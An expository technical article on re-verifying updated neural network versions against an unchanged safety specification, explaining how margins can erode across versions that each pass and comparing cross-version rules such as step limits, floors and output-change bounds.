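# Re-verifying successive versions of an AI model against an unchanged safety specification

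## Neural network verification and why updates undo it

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that aims to prove that a neural network's output is acceptable for every input in a stated region. Testing cannot prove this because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and the region contains infinitely many. Researchers mostly intend verification for networks whose rare mistakes could kill people, such as those in aircraft, cars and medical devices.

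A proof of this kind concerns one network with one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Networks in use seldom stay fixed, because developers retrain them, shrink them to run on cheaper hardware and repair their faults. Each change produces a new network that the old proof does not cover. Someone then has to check each new network against the same requirement for as long as the system stays in service.

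### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and passes the results through a simple function to the next layer. In most verification research that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the output is a linear function of the input, but verification is hard because 300 ReLUs allow up to 2^300 patterns. A version of a network is one fixed set of weights, and version 0 is the first version to be verified.

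A specification pairs a set of inputs with a set of allowed outputs. Verifying a network against it means proving that every input in the first set produces an output in the second. The specification's envelope is the set of behaviours it allows, and the edge of the envelope is the boundary between allowed and disallowed behaviour.

The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a system that warns pilots of collisions. Its prototype uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks when they built an early verifier, *Reluplex* (2017). Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, write out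 property 3 in full, with the inputs rescaled:

- the first input lies between −0.3035 and −0.2986, the second between −0.0095 and 0.0095, the third between 0.4934 and 0.5, and the last two between 0.3 and 0.5;
- for every such input, the advisory is something other than "no conflict".

In physical terms, another aircraft is close, almost directly ahead and flying towards one's own. (Pham and Sun read the advisory off the highest score, while other researchers use the lowest, but the requirement is the same.) Another common specification is local robustness, which requires every image within a small distance of a given image to receive the same label.

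### What a verifier proves

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a real counterexample. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", often for properties that are true.

The reason is over-approximation. To cover infinitely many inputs at once, a verifier computes a range that is sure to contain every possible output, but that range is usually too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. By algebra, z equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that handles one quantity at a time computes a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂,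 and therefore a range of −4 to 4 for z. This calculation doesn't account for the fact that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs and cannot both equal 2. As a result, it cannot prove the specification "z is at most 3.5", even though that specification is true.

Better methods carry linear expressions in the original inputs from layer to layer, and they get this example exactly right. They still have to approximate any ReLU whose input might be positive or negative, by enclosing the function between two straight lines. The resulting looseness in the bounds accumulates with depth.

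Branch and bound makes such a method complete. When a bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, such as "this ReLU is on" and "this ReLU is off", and bounds each separately. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four ReLUs. The first bound was −7, but the proof needed at least 0, and the accompanying counterexample was an artefact of the approximation. Four splits completed the proof.

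*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of the field's annual competition, which show how much splitting matters. Of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, 139 concern properties that hold. A deliberately simple entrant that propagates bounds and never splits proved 54 of them, while five tools that split proved all 139. Splitting can be slow, because each further ReLU can double the number of cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

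A verifier that is sound on paper can still have bugs, so how far a pass can be trusted also depends on the program that produced it. In the competition's main track, the organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample.

### Margin and certified bound

"Proved" is a yes-or-no answer, and it leaves out how much room there was to spare. The margin of a version is the smallest distance, over all specified inputs, between its output and the edge of the envelope. A verifier rarely knows the margin exactly. What it can supply is a certified bound, a proved lower limit on the margin. In the small example, with its limit of 3.5:

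- the largest true output is 2, so the margin is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5;
- if the verifier splits the range of x₂ at zero, its upper limit on the output falls from 4 to 3, so the certified bound is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5.

Splitting x₂ into quarters raises the certified bound to 1.0, even though the network has not changed. A difference between the certified bounds of two versions can therefore come from the weights or from how much computation the verifier used.

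ACAS Xu property 3 allows the same calculation on a real network. Pham and Sun store each proof as a certificate, a set of intermediate facts (here, a range for every neuron) from which a third party can recheck the property layer by layer. In the last layer, "no conflict" scores at most 1.7532 and the weak right turn at least 2.0411, so the right turn wins by at least 0.2879. The true margin may well be larger than this certified bound, since the highest score for one advisory and the lowest for the other need not occur at the same input.

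Verifiers do not normally report the margin because verification doesn't require it. A branch-and-bound run stops working on a case once its bound reaches zero, so finding the best provable bound takes extra runs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) had to use a series of separate verification queries to search for the smallest provable limit on how far a simplified stand-in for part of a language model departs from the original. They also attacked the stand-in to find the largest error they could produce, so the true worst case lay between the two figures.

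When a network's output is very close to the limit set by the specification, even the yes-or-no answer becomes unreliable, because computers round numbers and two programs can round the same output differently. The competition's organisers put counterexamples that satisfy the output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category, and Ladner and colleagues concede that the classification of such borderline cases can depend on the details of the software.

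### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verification has become much faster since 2017. The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of just under two minutes per query. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, had also won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

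The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the best tool proved all 18 of its properties. This result somewhat overstates what the tools can do, because some of those properties let only a single pixel vary, and the size of the input region matters as much as the size of the network. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 queries, 127 with proofs and 33 with counterexamples. On a set of queries chosen to be hard, it settled 38 of 60. The networks in that hard set were trained with methods meant to produce provable robustness, yet 2,994 of 60,000 queries about them were still open after 1,000 seconds each.

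Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single very wide layer can take up about 4 gigabytes of a graphics processor's memory before the verifier has stored any of its own working data. Ladner and Althoff worked on one layer at a time, even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, because verifiers do not yet scale to whole language models. The mathematical results on re-verification therefore concern networks with thousands or millions of parameters, and do not carry over directly to the general-purpose models that most people now mean by AI.

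### Why an update undoes the proof

Developers change a verified network for several ordinary reasons:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, often to suit a narrower task.
- Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, so that the network runs faster and takes up less memory.
- Pruning removes weights or units that contribute little.
- Repair alters weights to correct the output on inputs where the network went wrong.
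- Continual learning trains the network again and again as new data or tasks arrive, usually without access to all of the old data.

Each of them yields a new version, and a proof about the old version does not by itself establish anything about the new one. The steps of the proof are inequalities that the verifier computed from the old weights. In the small example, the last layer adds y₁ and y₂ with a weight of 1 on each. If the weight on y₁ rises to 1.8, the input x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives an output of 3.6, which is over the limit of 3.5. The property is now false, although the network's layout and the specification have not changed.

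The size of the change alone also doesn't determine whether the property still holds. Lowering that weight from 1 to 0 is a bigger change than raising it to 1.8, but the property still holds because the largest output stays at 2. If the margin had been zero, an increase of 0.01 would have broken the property. Reusing an old proof requires a further fact that relates the change in the weights to the margin that was left.

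Quantization and pruning are meant to leave a network's behaviour roughly as it was, whereas continual learning is meant to change it. Pham and Sun warn that verified properties are unlikely to survive when retraining causes catastrophic forgetting, a drastic change in what the network had learned before. But updates meant to preserve behaviour also need to be checked. Ugare and colleagues point out that complete verifiers have had to start from scratch after even a slight modification, so they proposed starting from the record of the earlier search. They also say developers still judge new networks mainly by their accuracy on test data because verifying from scratch takes so much computation.

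### The wider proposal, and two questions

This kind of verification is one part of a more ambitious plan that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to supply quantitative guarantees of safety, and that tests alone cannot provide them. Their plan combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation.

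Most research on re-verification uses a specification and a verifier but no world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, one can verify only the relation between inputs and outputs. For example, Property 3 rules out a bad advisory, but showing that the two aircraft will miss each other would also require a model of how aircraft and pilots respond.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to optimise further once it has done so. This is sensible, but when the system keeps changing, it means that two versions that both satisfy the specification count as equally safe, however close one of them is to violating it.

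In the small example, suppose three updates raise the weight on y₁ from 1 to 1.25, 1.5 and then 1.75. The largest output rises from 2 to 2.5, 3 and then 3.5. A complete verifier passes all four versions, although the margin falls from 1.5 to zero. Migration here means a fall in margin over successive versions, each of which passes the unchanged check. Four "proved" results would not reveal it, but a cross-version requirement, meaning a condition on two or more versions together, might. The competition's standard file format has only recently added support for such requirements. The edition that came into use in 2026 accepts several networks in one specification.

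That leaves two questions. How can developers find the time to repeat the proof for every new version when a single hard query can use up its entire time limit? And if every version passes, how close can the network get to violating the specification before anyone notices?

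## What a series of passes proves and what it leaves open

When a verifier passes version t, it proves that mₜ ≥ 0, where mₜ is the margin of version t. Nine passes prove nine such inequalities, each about only one version. They do not show the change in margin, mₜ − mₜ₋₁, from one version to the next.

An invented series of nine versions shows what this leaves out:

| Version | Margin | Change | Check |
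|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | pass |
| 1 | 8.5 | −1.5 | pass |
| 2 | 7.2 | −1.3 | pass |
| 3 | 6 | −1.2 | pass |
| 4 | 4.5 | −1.5 | pass |
| 5 | 3 | −1.5 | pass |
| 6 | 1.8 | −1.2 | pass |
| 7 | 0.9 | −0.9 | pass |
| 8 | 0.4 | −0.5 | pass |

By version 8 the network has lost 96% of its original margin, but the last column shows none of this loss. Two consecutive passes imply that the newer version lost no more margin than the older one had, but it could still have lost all of that margin.

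Marzari, Corsi and colleagues argue in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that a yes-or-no answer is generally not enough to understand a network. Their example is a pair of networks that both fail, one on a small patch of inputs and the other on many scattered patches. Measuring how much of the input region violates the property would tell those two apart. It would not separate version 0 from version 8, which have no violating inputs and differ only in margin.

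Better verification also lets versions get closer to violating the specification. A weaker verifier would have interrupted this series just because its bounds are loose. Suppose an incomplete verifier always produces a certified bound 2 units below the true margin. It proves version 5, with a bound of 1, but its bound for version 6 is −0.2, so it returns "unknown" and the developer has to stop or find a better tool. A complete verifier passes versions 6, 7 and 8.

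### When training pushes toward the edge

Whether to expect migration depends largely on what the training rewards. In a deliberately simple model, each version is a number θ, starting at 0 for version 0. The specification requires 10 − θ ≥ 0, and the margin is 10 − θ. If training maximises θ, the best allowed value is 10, where the margin is zero. If training maximises −(θ − 6)², which peaks at θ = 6, it stops there with a margin of 4, and the specification does not affect the result.

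A rule called complementary slackness covers both cases. As Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, explain it, each constraint gets a multiplier λ, which is never negative and measures how strongly the constraint holds the objective back. At the optimum, λ times the unused room must equal zero, so either the constraint has no room left or it has no influence. In the simple model, the slope of the objective must also equal λ at the optimum:

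- When the objective is θ, its slope is 1 everywhere. So λ = 1, and 10 − θ has to be zero.
- When the objective is −(θ − 6)², its slope at the edge is −8, which λ cannot equal. So λ = 0, the slope is zero, and θ = 6.

Specifications usually contain several properties, and an optimum can reach the limits set by only some of them. Bandeira and colleagues give an example that maximises 3x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ must each be between 0 and 4 and their sum can be at most 6. The best choice is x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2. This reaches the upper limits on x₁ and the sum, but x₂ is still 2 below its upper limit. If these limits were safety properties, the margin would be zero, because the margin is the smallest distance to any limit.

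The early versions in a series may not show which kind of objective is at work. Both objectives in the simple model raise θ from 0 at first, and the margins of versions 0 to 4 in the table fit either. Version 5, with a margin of 3, is the first past the peak at θ = 6.

In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn to get reward while keeping their average cost under a limit. They prove that if every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it, then every policy that is best within the limit has an average cost equal to the limit. To see why, suppose the best allowed policy has a cost of 6 under a limit of 10, and the best unrestricted policy has a cost of 20 and gets more reward. Mixing a small share of the second policy into the first changes reward and cost in proportion to that share. The mixture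 gets more reward than the first policy and stays within the limit as long as the share is at most 4/14, so the first policy was not the best allowed.

The theorem does not carry over directly to verified networks. Its cost is an average over many runs, whereas a margin concerns the worst input. It also covers all policies, so it applies to a particular kind of network only if that kind can represent the best policy. Still, the condition it relies on seems common. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) considers controllers that must meet a required probability of safety. It notes that the lowest-cost controller may already be safe enough, but that more often it is not, and the safest controller has too high a cost.

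Training may also stop short of an optimum that lies on the edge. Fan and colleagues tested three methods on one simulated navigation task. Two existing methods settled well inside the cost limit. Their own method, designed to seek out the limit, stayed closest to it and earned the most reward. Some networks may therefore keep a margin only because their training was inefficient. Each further round of training, or a better training method, could remove that margin.

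Repair can bring a version to the edge of the specification more directly. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller that replaces any unsafe command with the nearest safe one, which always lies on the boundary of the safe set. Similarly, a developer who repairs a failing version with the smallest change that lets it pass puts it on the boundary of what the specification allows. In the simple model, this repair turns a candidate with θ = 11 into one with θ = 10, which has zero margin.

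Margin is also vulnerable because nothing in ordinary retraining rewards it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot whose objective includes only some of the things a person cares about. All of those things, included or not, compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimisation converges, everything the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value, because any surplus could have gone towards something the objective includes. For margin, that lowest value is zero, because a model with negative margin would fail the unchanged check. The comparison holds only while margin and performance compete. With the peaked objective, they stop competing at θ = 6, so retraining does not remove the margin that is left.

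### Updates that push in no particular direction

Versions can also migrate toward the edge when nothing favours it. In a simple model, each version is a point inside the envelope, and the envelope is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between any two allowed points is also allowed. For each update, the developer tries a random step of limited length, keeps the new version if it passes, and otherwise keeps the old one and tries again.

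Mathematicians call this process the ball walk. *In-and-Out* (2024) states that in the long run it spreads evenly over the whole convex region. This happens because a step from x to y is as likely as a step from y to x, so the movements cancel out once the points are evenly spread. *Simple Monte Carlo and the Metropolis Algorithm* proves convergence using convexity, which guarantees a positive minimum chance of staying inside the region from every point.

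An even spread doesn't favour the edge, but in many dimensions most of the space is near the edge. Bandeira and colleagues show that if a ball in d dimensions shrinks by a fraction ε of its radius, it keeps (1 − ε)^d of its volume. The share of the volume within 5% of the radius from the surface is therefore 1 − 0.95^d:

- about 10% for d = 2;
- about 40% for d = 10;
- about 99.4% for d = 100.

If the ball has a radius of 10, so that a version at its centre has the same margin as version 0, the average margin after a long walk in d dimensions is 10/(d + 1), or about 3.3 in two dimensions and 0.1 in a hundred.

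The speed of this drift also matters, because a real series of versions is short. In a hundred dimensions, a random step is almost always nearly at right angles to the line from the centre, so it leads outwards. From a distance of 5, a step of length 1 leads to a distance of √26, or about 5.1. Starting at the centre, n such steps lead to a distance of roughly √n. Eight updates would lower the margin from 10 to about 7.2, and it would take about 90 to reach the outermost 5%. Random steps of that size could not explain the fall to 0.4 in the table, which would need much larger steps or a push from the objective.

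Unlike the steps in this model, real updates are not symmetric, because training follows an objective and developers keep the versions that perform better. The walk can also spread slowly. *Improved quantum volume estimation with transducers and amortized quantum walks* (2026) notes that it is slow to leave the corners of a convex region, so a short series may never come close to an even spread.

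It would also be a mistake to set d equal to the number of weights, because distance between weights doesn't measure distance between outputs. In a ReLU network, a developer can double the weights and the constant going into a unit and halve the weights coming out of it without changing any output, and so without changing the margin. The set of passing weights also isn't generally convex. Swapping two hidden units gives a network with identical behaviour, but averaging the two sets of weights can give a different network that fails. The 99.4% figure therefore applies to balls and doesn't give the probability that a hundredth-generation network is close to the edge.

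Evolutionary biology offers a partial test of the idea, since mutations are random and selection removes proteins that do not work. Natural proteins tend to be only just stable enough to hold their shape. *Selection for Protein Stability Enriches for Epistatic Interactions* gives the prevailing explanation, which is that far more amino-acid sequences are marginally stable than maximally stable. (There is a rival view, which *On the limits of marginal protein folding stability* also discusses, that the physics of folding sets the limit.)

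In *Functionality and the evolution of marginal stability in proteins*, Williams, Pollock and Goldstein (2007) simulated populations of 1,000 simple proteins. Proteins that bound a target molecule more strongly reproduced more, but the advantage levelled off once binding was strong. The proteins ended up marginally stable even though this gave them no advantage. In one run, after 10,000 generations, Williams and colleagues sharply lowered the binding strength the proteins needed, and average binding strength quickly fell. It fell because more mutations weakened binding than strengthened it, not because selection favoured weaker binding.

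Another simulation gave a contrasting result. In *Neutral evolution of Protein-protein interactions*, Noirel and Simonson (2007) used a pass-or-fail rule under which all viable proteins did equally well. The simulated populations settled well above the minimum binding strength. Proteins close to the minimum were rarer because a larger share of their mutations were lethal.

The two results suggest that what happens after a failed update matters. In Noirel and Simonson's population, a lethal mutation ends a line of descent, and the descendants of safer proteins replace it. In the ball walk, a failed step is discarded and the walk continues from the same point. A developer with one product who retries until something passes is closer to the ball walk. A company that developed many versions side by side and dropped those whose updates kept failing would tend to keep the ones with more margin.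 A later section describes simulated approval policies for medical software that also produce a gradual decline.

### When a small margin matters

If the specification is right, migration does no harm, because a margin of 0.4 still satisfies it. A developer who trusts the specification completely has no safety reason to prefer either version.

Suppose instead that the specification's edge is 1 unit too far out, so that outputs in the last unit before it are dangerous. A version is then safe only if its margin is at least 1. Versions 0 to 6 are safe. Version 7 has a margin of 0.9, so it is unsafe even though a verifier has proved that it meets the specification, and so is version 8. In general, a version with margin m can tolerate an edge that is too far out by up to m. Version 0 could tolerate an error of 10 units, but version 8 can tolerate only 0.4.

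The mistake was there from the start, and seven versions ran safely despite it. Their record is not evidence that the edge is in the right place, because none of them produced an output in the disputed unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an incomplete specification is not automatically unsafe. Whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. Migration can make a harmless omission dangerous because it changes what the system does but not the specification.

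Work on optimisation shows that a small error can be enough to break a constraint. *De-risking solutions to optimization problems* (2026) examines a published test problem with 17 variables and 209 constraints. At the optimum, one constraint had 0.024 units of room left. Changing a single coefficient by 1% broke that constraint by 0.745 units, or 57.5% of its limit. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 standard problems and found that slight changes in the data could make optimal solutions severely violate their constraints. Neither work concerns neural networks, but both deal with solutions that an optimiser has pushed against their constraints, and training would push a network there too if its objective improved toward the limits of the specification.

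### The objection that margin is there to be used

An engineer might reply that unused margin is waste. Fan and colleagues take roughly this view of the cost limit in their own setting. They prove that when reward and cost rise together, an agent with some of its budget left can use part of it to gain reward without exceeding the limit. Someone chose the limit, presumably with care, and a system that stays far inside it gives up performance for no stated reason. If the developers want a margin of 1, they should write it into the specification so that the ordinary check enforces it.

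This objection is right for errors of a known size. If the specification had required a margin of 1 from the start, versions 7 and 8 would fail and nobody would need to watch the trend. The extra protection may also require little sacrifice. In a small example from *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025), the optimal value of 0.5 fails when one coefficient is 1.99. Raising the value to 0.5025 satisfies the constraint again and makes the objective only half a percent worse. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that solutions designed to withstand uncertain data lost almost nothing in optimality across their 90 problems.

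But a built-in buffer protects only against errors whose size someone has already estimated. The robust solution of 0.5025 works because the analyst declared in advance how far the coefficient could vary. If the buffer in the running example is 1 unit and the real error is 2, version 6, with its margin of 1.8, passes the stricter check but is unsafe. A larger buffer doesn't solve the problem, because training can push versions up to the new limit as it did to the old one.

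Developers may not be able to write a specification with no such errors. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that a perfect statement of what an AI system should be rewarded for is routinely impossible, just as economists accept that a contract covering every eventuality is. One response in contract law is to sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it when more information arrives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion. In their model, a person who keeps revising the robot's objective can ensure that things improve, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly between revisions.

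Margin helps only if a limit in the specification is slightly misplaced. If the specification leaves out a whole category of dangerous behaviour, a version can be 10 units from every written limit and still be dangerous. A large margin can also reduce performance, so the possibility of unknown errors doesn't justify forbidding every fall in margin. But it does give developers a reason to detect a fall from 10 to 3 while they still have time to reconsider where the limit should be. To do that, they need a requirement that compares versions.

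## Requirements that compare versions

To notice a fall in margin, a developer needs a rule for deciding from a series of margins whether to continue or stop. The table below applies five such rules to the previous section's invented series of nine versions, whose margins are 10, 8.5, 7.2, 6, 4.5, 3, 1.8, 0.9 and 0.4. The margin of version t is mₜ, and a rule triggers at the first version that breaks it.

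| Rule | Condition on version t | Triggers at |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit of 2 | mₜ₋₁ − mₜ ≤ 2 | never |
| Total limit of 5 | m₀ − mₜ ≤ 5 | version 4 (margin 4.5) |
| Floor of 2 | mₜ ≥ 2 | version 6 (margin 1.8) |
| Budget of 5 | all falls so far add up to at most 5 | version 4 (margin 4.5) |
| Ban on falls | mₜ ≥ mₜ₋₁ | version 1 (margin 8.5) |

### Comparing with the previous version or with the first

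The step limit never triggers because the largest single fall is 1.5. To see how much it lets through in total, suppose that no update lowers the margin by more than ε. After n updates,

m₀ − mₙ = (m₀ − m₁) + (m₁ − m₂) + … + (mₙ₋₁ − mₙ) ≤ nε.

The margins in the middle cancel, and each of the n brackets is at most ε, so the total loss is at most nε. A series that loses exactly ε at every update reaches this bound, so the rule can't guarantee a smaller loss. With ε = 2, five updates can use up a margin of 10.

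A smaller ε helps only if the developer knows how many updates are coming. To keep a margin of 5 through eight updates, ε would have to be 5/8, or 0.625, and every update in the series except the last loses more than that. The step limit is also easy to get around, even by accident. A change that loses 3 triggers it unless the change is released as two updates that lose 1.5 each. The rule can still catch a sudden loss, for instance from a training run that went wrong.

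The total limit allows the same loss regardless of the number of updates. Version 3 passes with a loss of 4, but version 4 fails with a loss of 5.5. The drawback is that version 0 remains the standard permanently, even if it was unusually cautious or the conditions it was trained for have changed. In the simple model with the peaked objective, training would have stopped by itself at a margin of 4, but the total limit stops it at 5, so the network never reaches its best performance.

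Someone will eventually want to replace the reference version, and each replacement renews the allowance for losses. Suppose the developer reviews version 4 and accepts it as the new reference. Its margin is 4.5, so any later version that lost more than 5 would already fail the ordinary check. The total limit no longer has any effect, and versions 5 to 8 all pass. If the developer replaces the reference at every update, the total limit becomes a step limit. The total limit therefore works only if replacing the reference requires more justification than an ordinary update. The two limits also work well together, because the step limit catches sudden losses and the total limit catches gradual ones.

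### Floors, budgets and bans

A floor is the easiest rule to enforce, because the developer only has to move the edge of the envelope inwards by 2 and run an ordinary verifier on the new version alone. But like the built-in buffer in the previous section, a floor is only a tighter specification with its own edge. In the series, no version fails the floor until the network has lost 82% of its margin.

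Because m₀ is fixed, the total limit m₀ − mₜ ≤ 5 is equivalent to a floor on the margin, mₜ ≥ m₀ − 5. To set a floor directly, somebody has to estimate how far the specification might be wrong. The total limit instead preserves all but 5 of whatever margin version 0 happened to have, so a version 0 with a margin of 30 would lead to a floor of 25.

The budget adds up the falls and ignores the rises. In the running example the margin never rises, so the falls add up to the fall from version 0. The budget therefore triggers at the same version as the total limit. The two rules differ when a margin recovers, as in the sequence 10, 7, 10, 7. The fall from version 0 is never more than 3, but the falls add up to 6 and break the budget. In general, the sum of the falls equals the fall from version 0 plus the sum of the rises, so a budget is never more lenient than a total limit of the same size.

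One argument for a budget is that a version with a reduced margin may be in service for months before the next version restores the margin. But ordinary fluctuation will eventually use up any budget. A margin that alternates between 10 and 9.9 exhausts a budget of 5 after 50 falls, even though it never drops more than 0.1 below its starting value.

The ban on falls keeps the whole margin by rejecting version 1, but it also blocks most learning. Where better performance means a lower margin, the ban rejects every improvement and the network stays at version 0. Most random updates would fail too. In the hundred-dimensional ball of the previous section, a random step of length 1 from a point 5 units from the centre leads outwards about 84% of the time, and a step from the centre always does. The ban also makes any chance rise in the margin the new minimum for later versions.

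### Limiting the change in output

A developer can also compare the outputs of two versions directly. Suppose that versions f and g differ by at most δ on every specified input. Then their margins also differ by at most δ:

- Take the input on which g comes closest to the edge. Its distance from the edge there is g's margin.
- On the same input, f's output is within δ of g's, so f's distance from the edge is at most g's margin plus δ.
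- The margin of f is its smallest distance over all inputs, so it too is at most g's margin plus δ.
- Swapping f and g gives the same inequality in the other direction.

A limit of 2 on the change in output therefore guarantees a step limit of 2 on the margin.

A new version can have the same margin as the old one and still give different outputs. In the small network from the first section, the output was 2x₁, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and an output limit of 3.5. If an update changes both weights in the last layer from 1 to −1, the output becomes −2x₁. The largest output is still 2 and the margin is still 1.5, but the output at x₁ = 1 has changed from 2 to −2. Under all five rules, this update would count as no change.

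An output limit restricts changes in both directions, so it also restricts improvements. Raising version 8's margin from 0.4 back to 10 would require at least one output to change by 9.6 or more, by the result above. With an output limit of 2 per update, that would take at least five updates. A step limit on the margin would allow the repair in one update, because it restricts only falls. The output limit would also delay corrections to outputs that are far from the edge. However, it catches changes that the specification doesn't cover, such as the reversal from 2 to −2, which a large margin doesn't prevent.

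A compromise is to let the output on each input move any distance away from the edge but at most 5 units towards it, compared with version 0. If mₜ(x) is the distance between version t's output on input x and the edge, the condition is m₀(x) − mₜ(x) ≤ 5 for every x. This condition implies the total limit and is stricter, because an input that had 40 units to spare in version 0 must keep at least 35. To check it, a developer needs a tool that compares two networks on the same input. A later section describes such tools.

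### Hyperproperties

An ordinary specification applies to each run of a program separately, so one bad run is enough to show that the program violates it. In computer science, a hyperproperty is a condition that relates several runs. *Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability* (2023), which cites Clarkson and Schneider's 2010 work for the concept, notes that the runs may come from one program or from several. Requirements that compare versions of a model relate runs from several programs, because each version is a separate program.

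Some hyperproperties are easier to check because a fixed number of runs, k, is always enough to demonstrate a violation. These are called k-safety properties. The input-by-input limit is a 2-safety property, because any violation can be demonstrated by running one input through both versions.

In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) show how to verify 2-safety for two inputs to the same network. One of their properties requires that whenever the network is confident about an input, every nearby input gets the same label. They use self-composition, which treats two copies of the network as a single network, and check the combined network with a verifier they extended. To compare two versions, a developer would give the second copy the new weights and feed both copies the same input. The combined network has twice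 as many ReLUs (600 instead of 300 for ACAS Xu), and worst-case verification time grows exponentially with that number, so verification can take much more than twice as long.

Rules about the smallest margin have a more awkward form. In terms of single runs, the step limit of 2 requires that for every input x to the new version there is some input x′ to the old one such that the old version's distance from the edge at x′ is at most 2 more than the new version's distance at x. No pair of runs can refute this, because a refutation has to rule out every x′. To prove a "for every, there exists" condition like this one, the verifier must find a suitable x′ for each x and also prove the relation between the runs.

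The developer can compute the old version's margin once, store it, and check the new version against a limit shifted by that amount. The comparison then becomes an ordinary specification for a single network and takes about as much computation to check as a floor. But the developer can usually store only a certified bound on the margin, which causes problems when the two versions' bounds are not equally tight.

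### How many inputs are near the edge

A margin describes only the worst input. Suppose a network has one input, x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its output must be at most 10. Version A computes 8x. Version B computes 80x until x reaches 0.1 and then stays at 8. Both have a maximum output of 8 and a margin of 2, so an update from A to B passes all five rules.

Now count an input as near the edge if its output is 7 or more:

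- In version A, these are the inputs from 0.875 upwards, or 12.5% of the total.
- In version B, they are the inputs from 0.0875 upwards, or 91.25%.

If the limit should have been 7, both versions are unsafe, but A violates it on one input in eight and B on nine in ten. The update would have failed the input-by-input limit, because at x = 0.1 the distance from the edge falls from 9.2 to 2. Another option is to measure the share of inputs near the edge in each version and limit its growth.

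Researchers have developed methods for a closely related task, measuring how much of the input region violates a property. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) call this share the violation rate in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. The same methods can count near-edge inputs if the developer first tightens the limit, here from 10 to 7. If a version passes the original check, every input that violates the tighter limit is near the edge.

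Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any point in the input region violates the property and whether any point satisfies it. If the region contains both kinds of point, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. It stops when every piece either entirely satisfies or entirely violates the property, then adds up the sizes of the violating pieces. On a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, it found 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, or 87.7%.

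Counting violations is harder than verifying that there are none. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting them is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem in NP. In October 2026, *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* still described exact computation of such input sets as infeasible in general. In the 2023 experiments, the exact counter took between three and four hours on small networks with two inputs, and it had not finished after 24 hours on networks with five inputs.

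Marzari and colleagues also built an approximate counter. It samples some violations, splits the region so that about half of them lie on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. It then scales the result back up. They repeated the whole procedure 350 times to get intervals that are correct with at least 99% confidence. They tried it on ACAS Xu property 2, which forbids "no conflict" from getting the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Of the 45 networks, 34 violate this property. Each network took about four hours, and one network's interval was 2.35% to 5.22%, which is too wide to detect most changes between successive versions.

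*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents a program that computes an interval certain to contain the true violation rate. The interval narrows as the program runs. The program uses branch and bound to split the input region into pieces, raising the lower limit when it proves that a piece violates the property and reducing the upper limit when it proves that a piece satisfies it. The table gives the intervals for two ACAS Xu networks on property 2, along with exact values that another tool computed on different hardware.

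| Running time | Network 4,3 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.90–4.13% |
| 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 1.55–3.10% |
| 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 1.97–2.57% |
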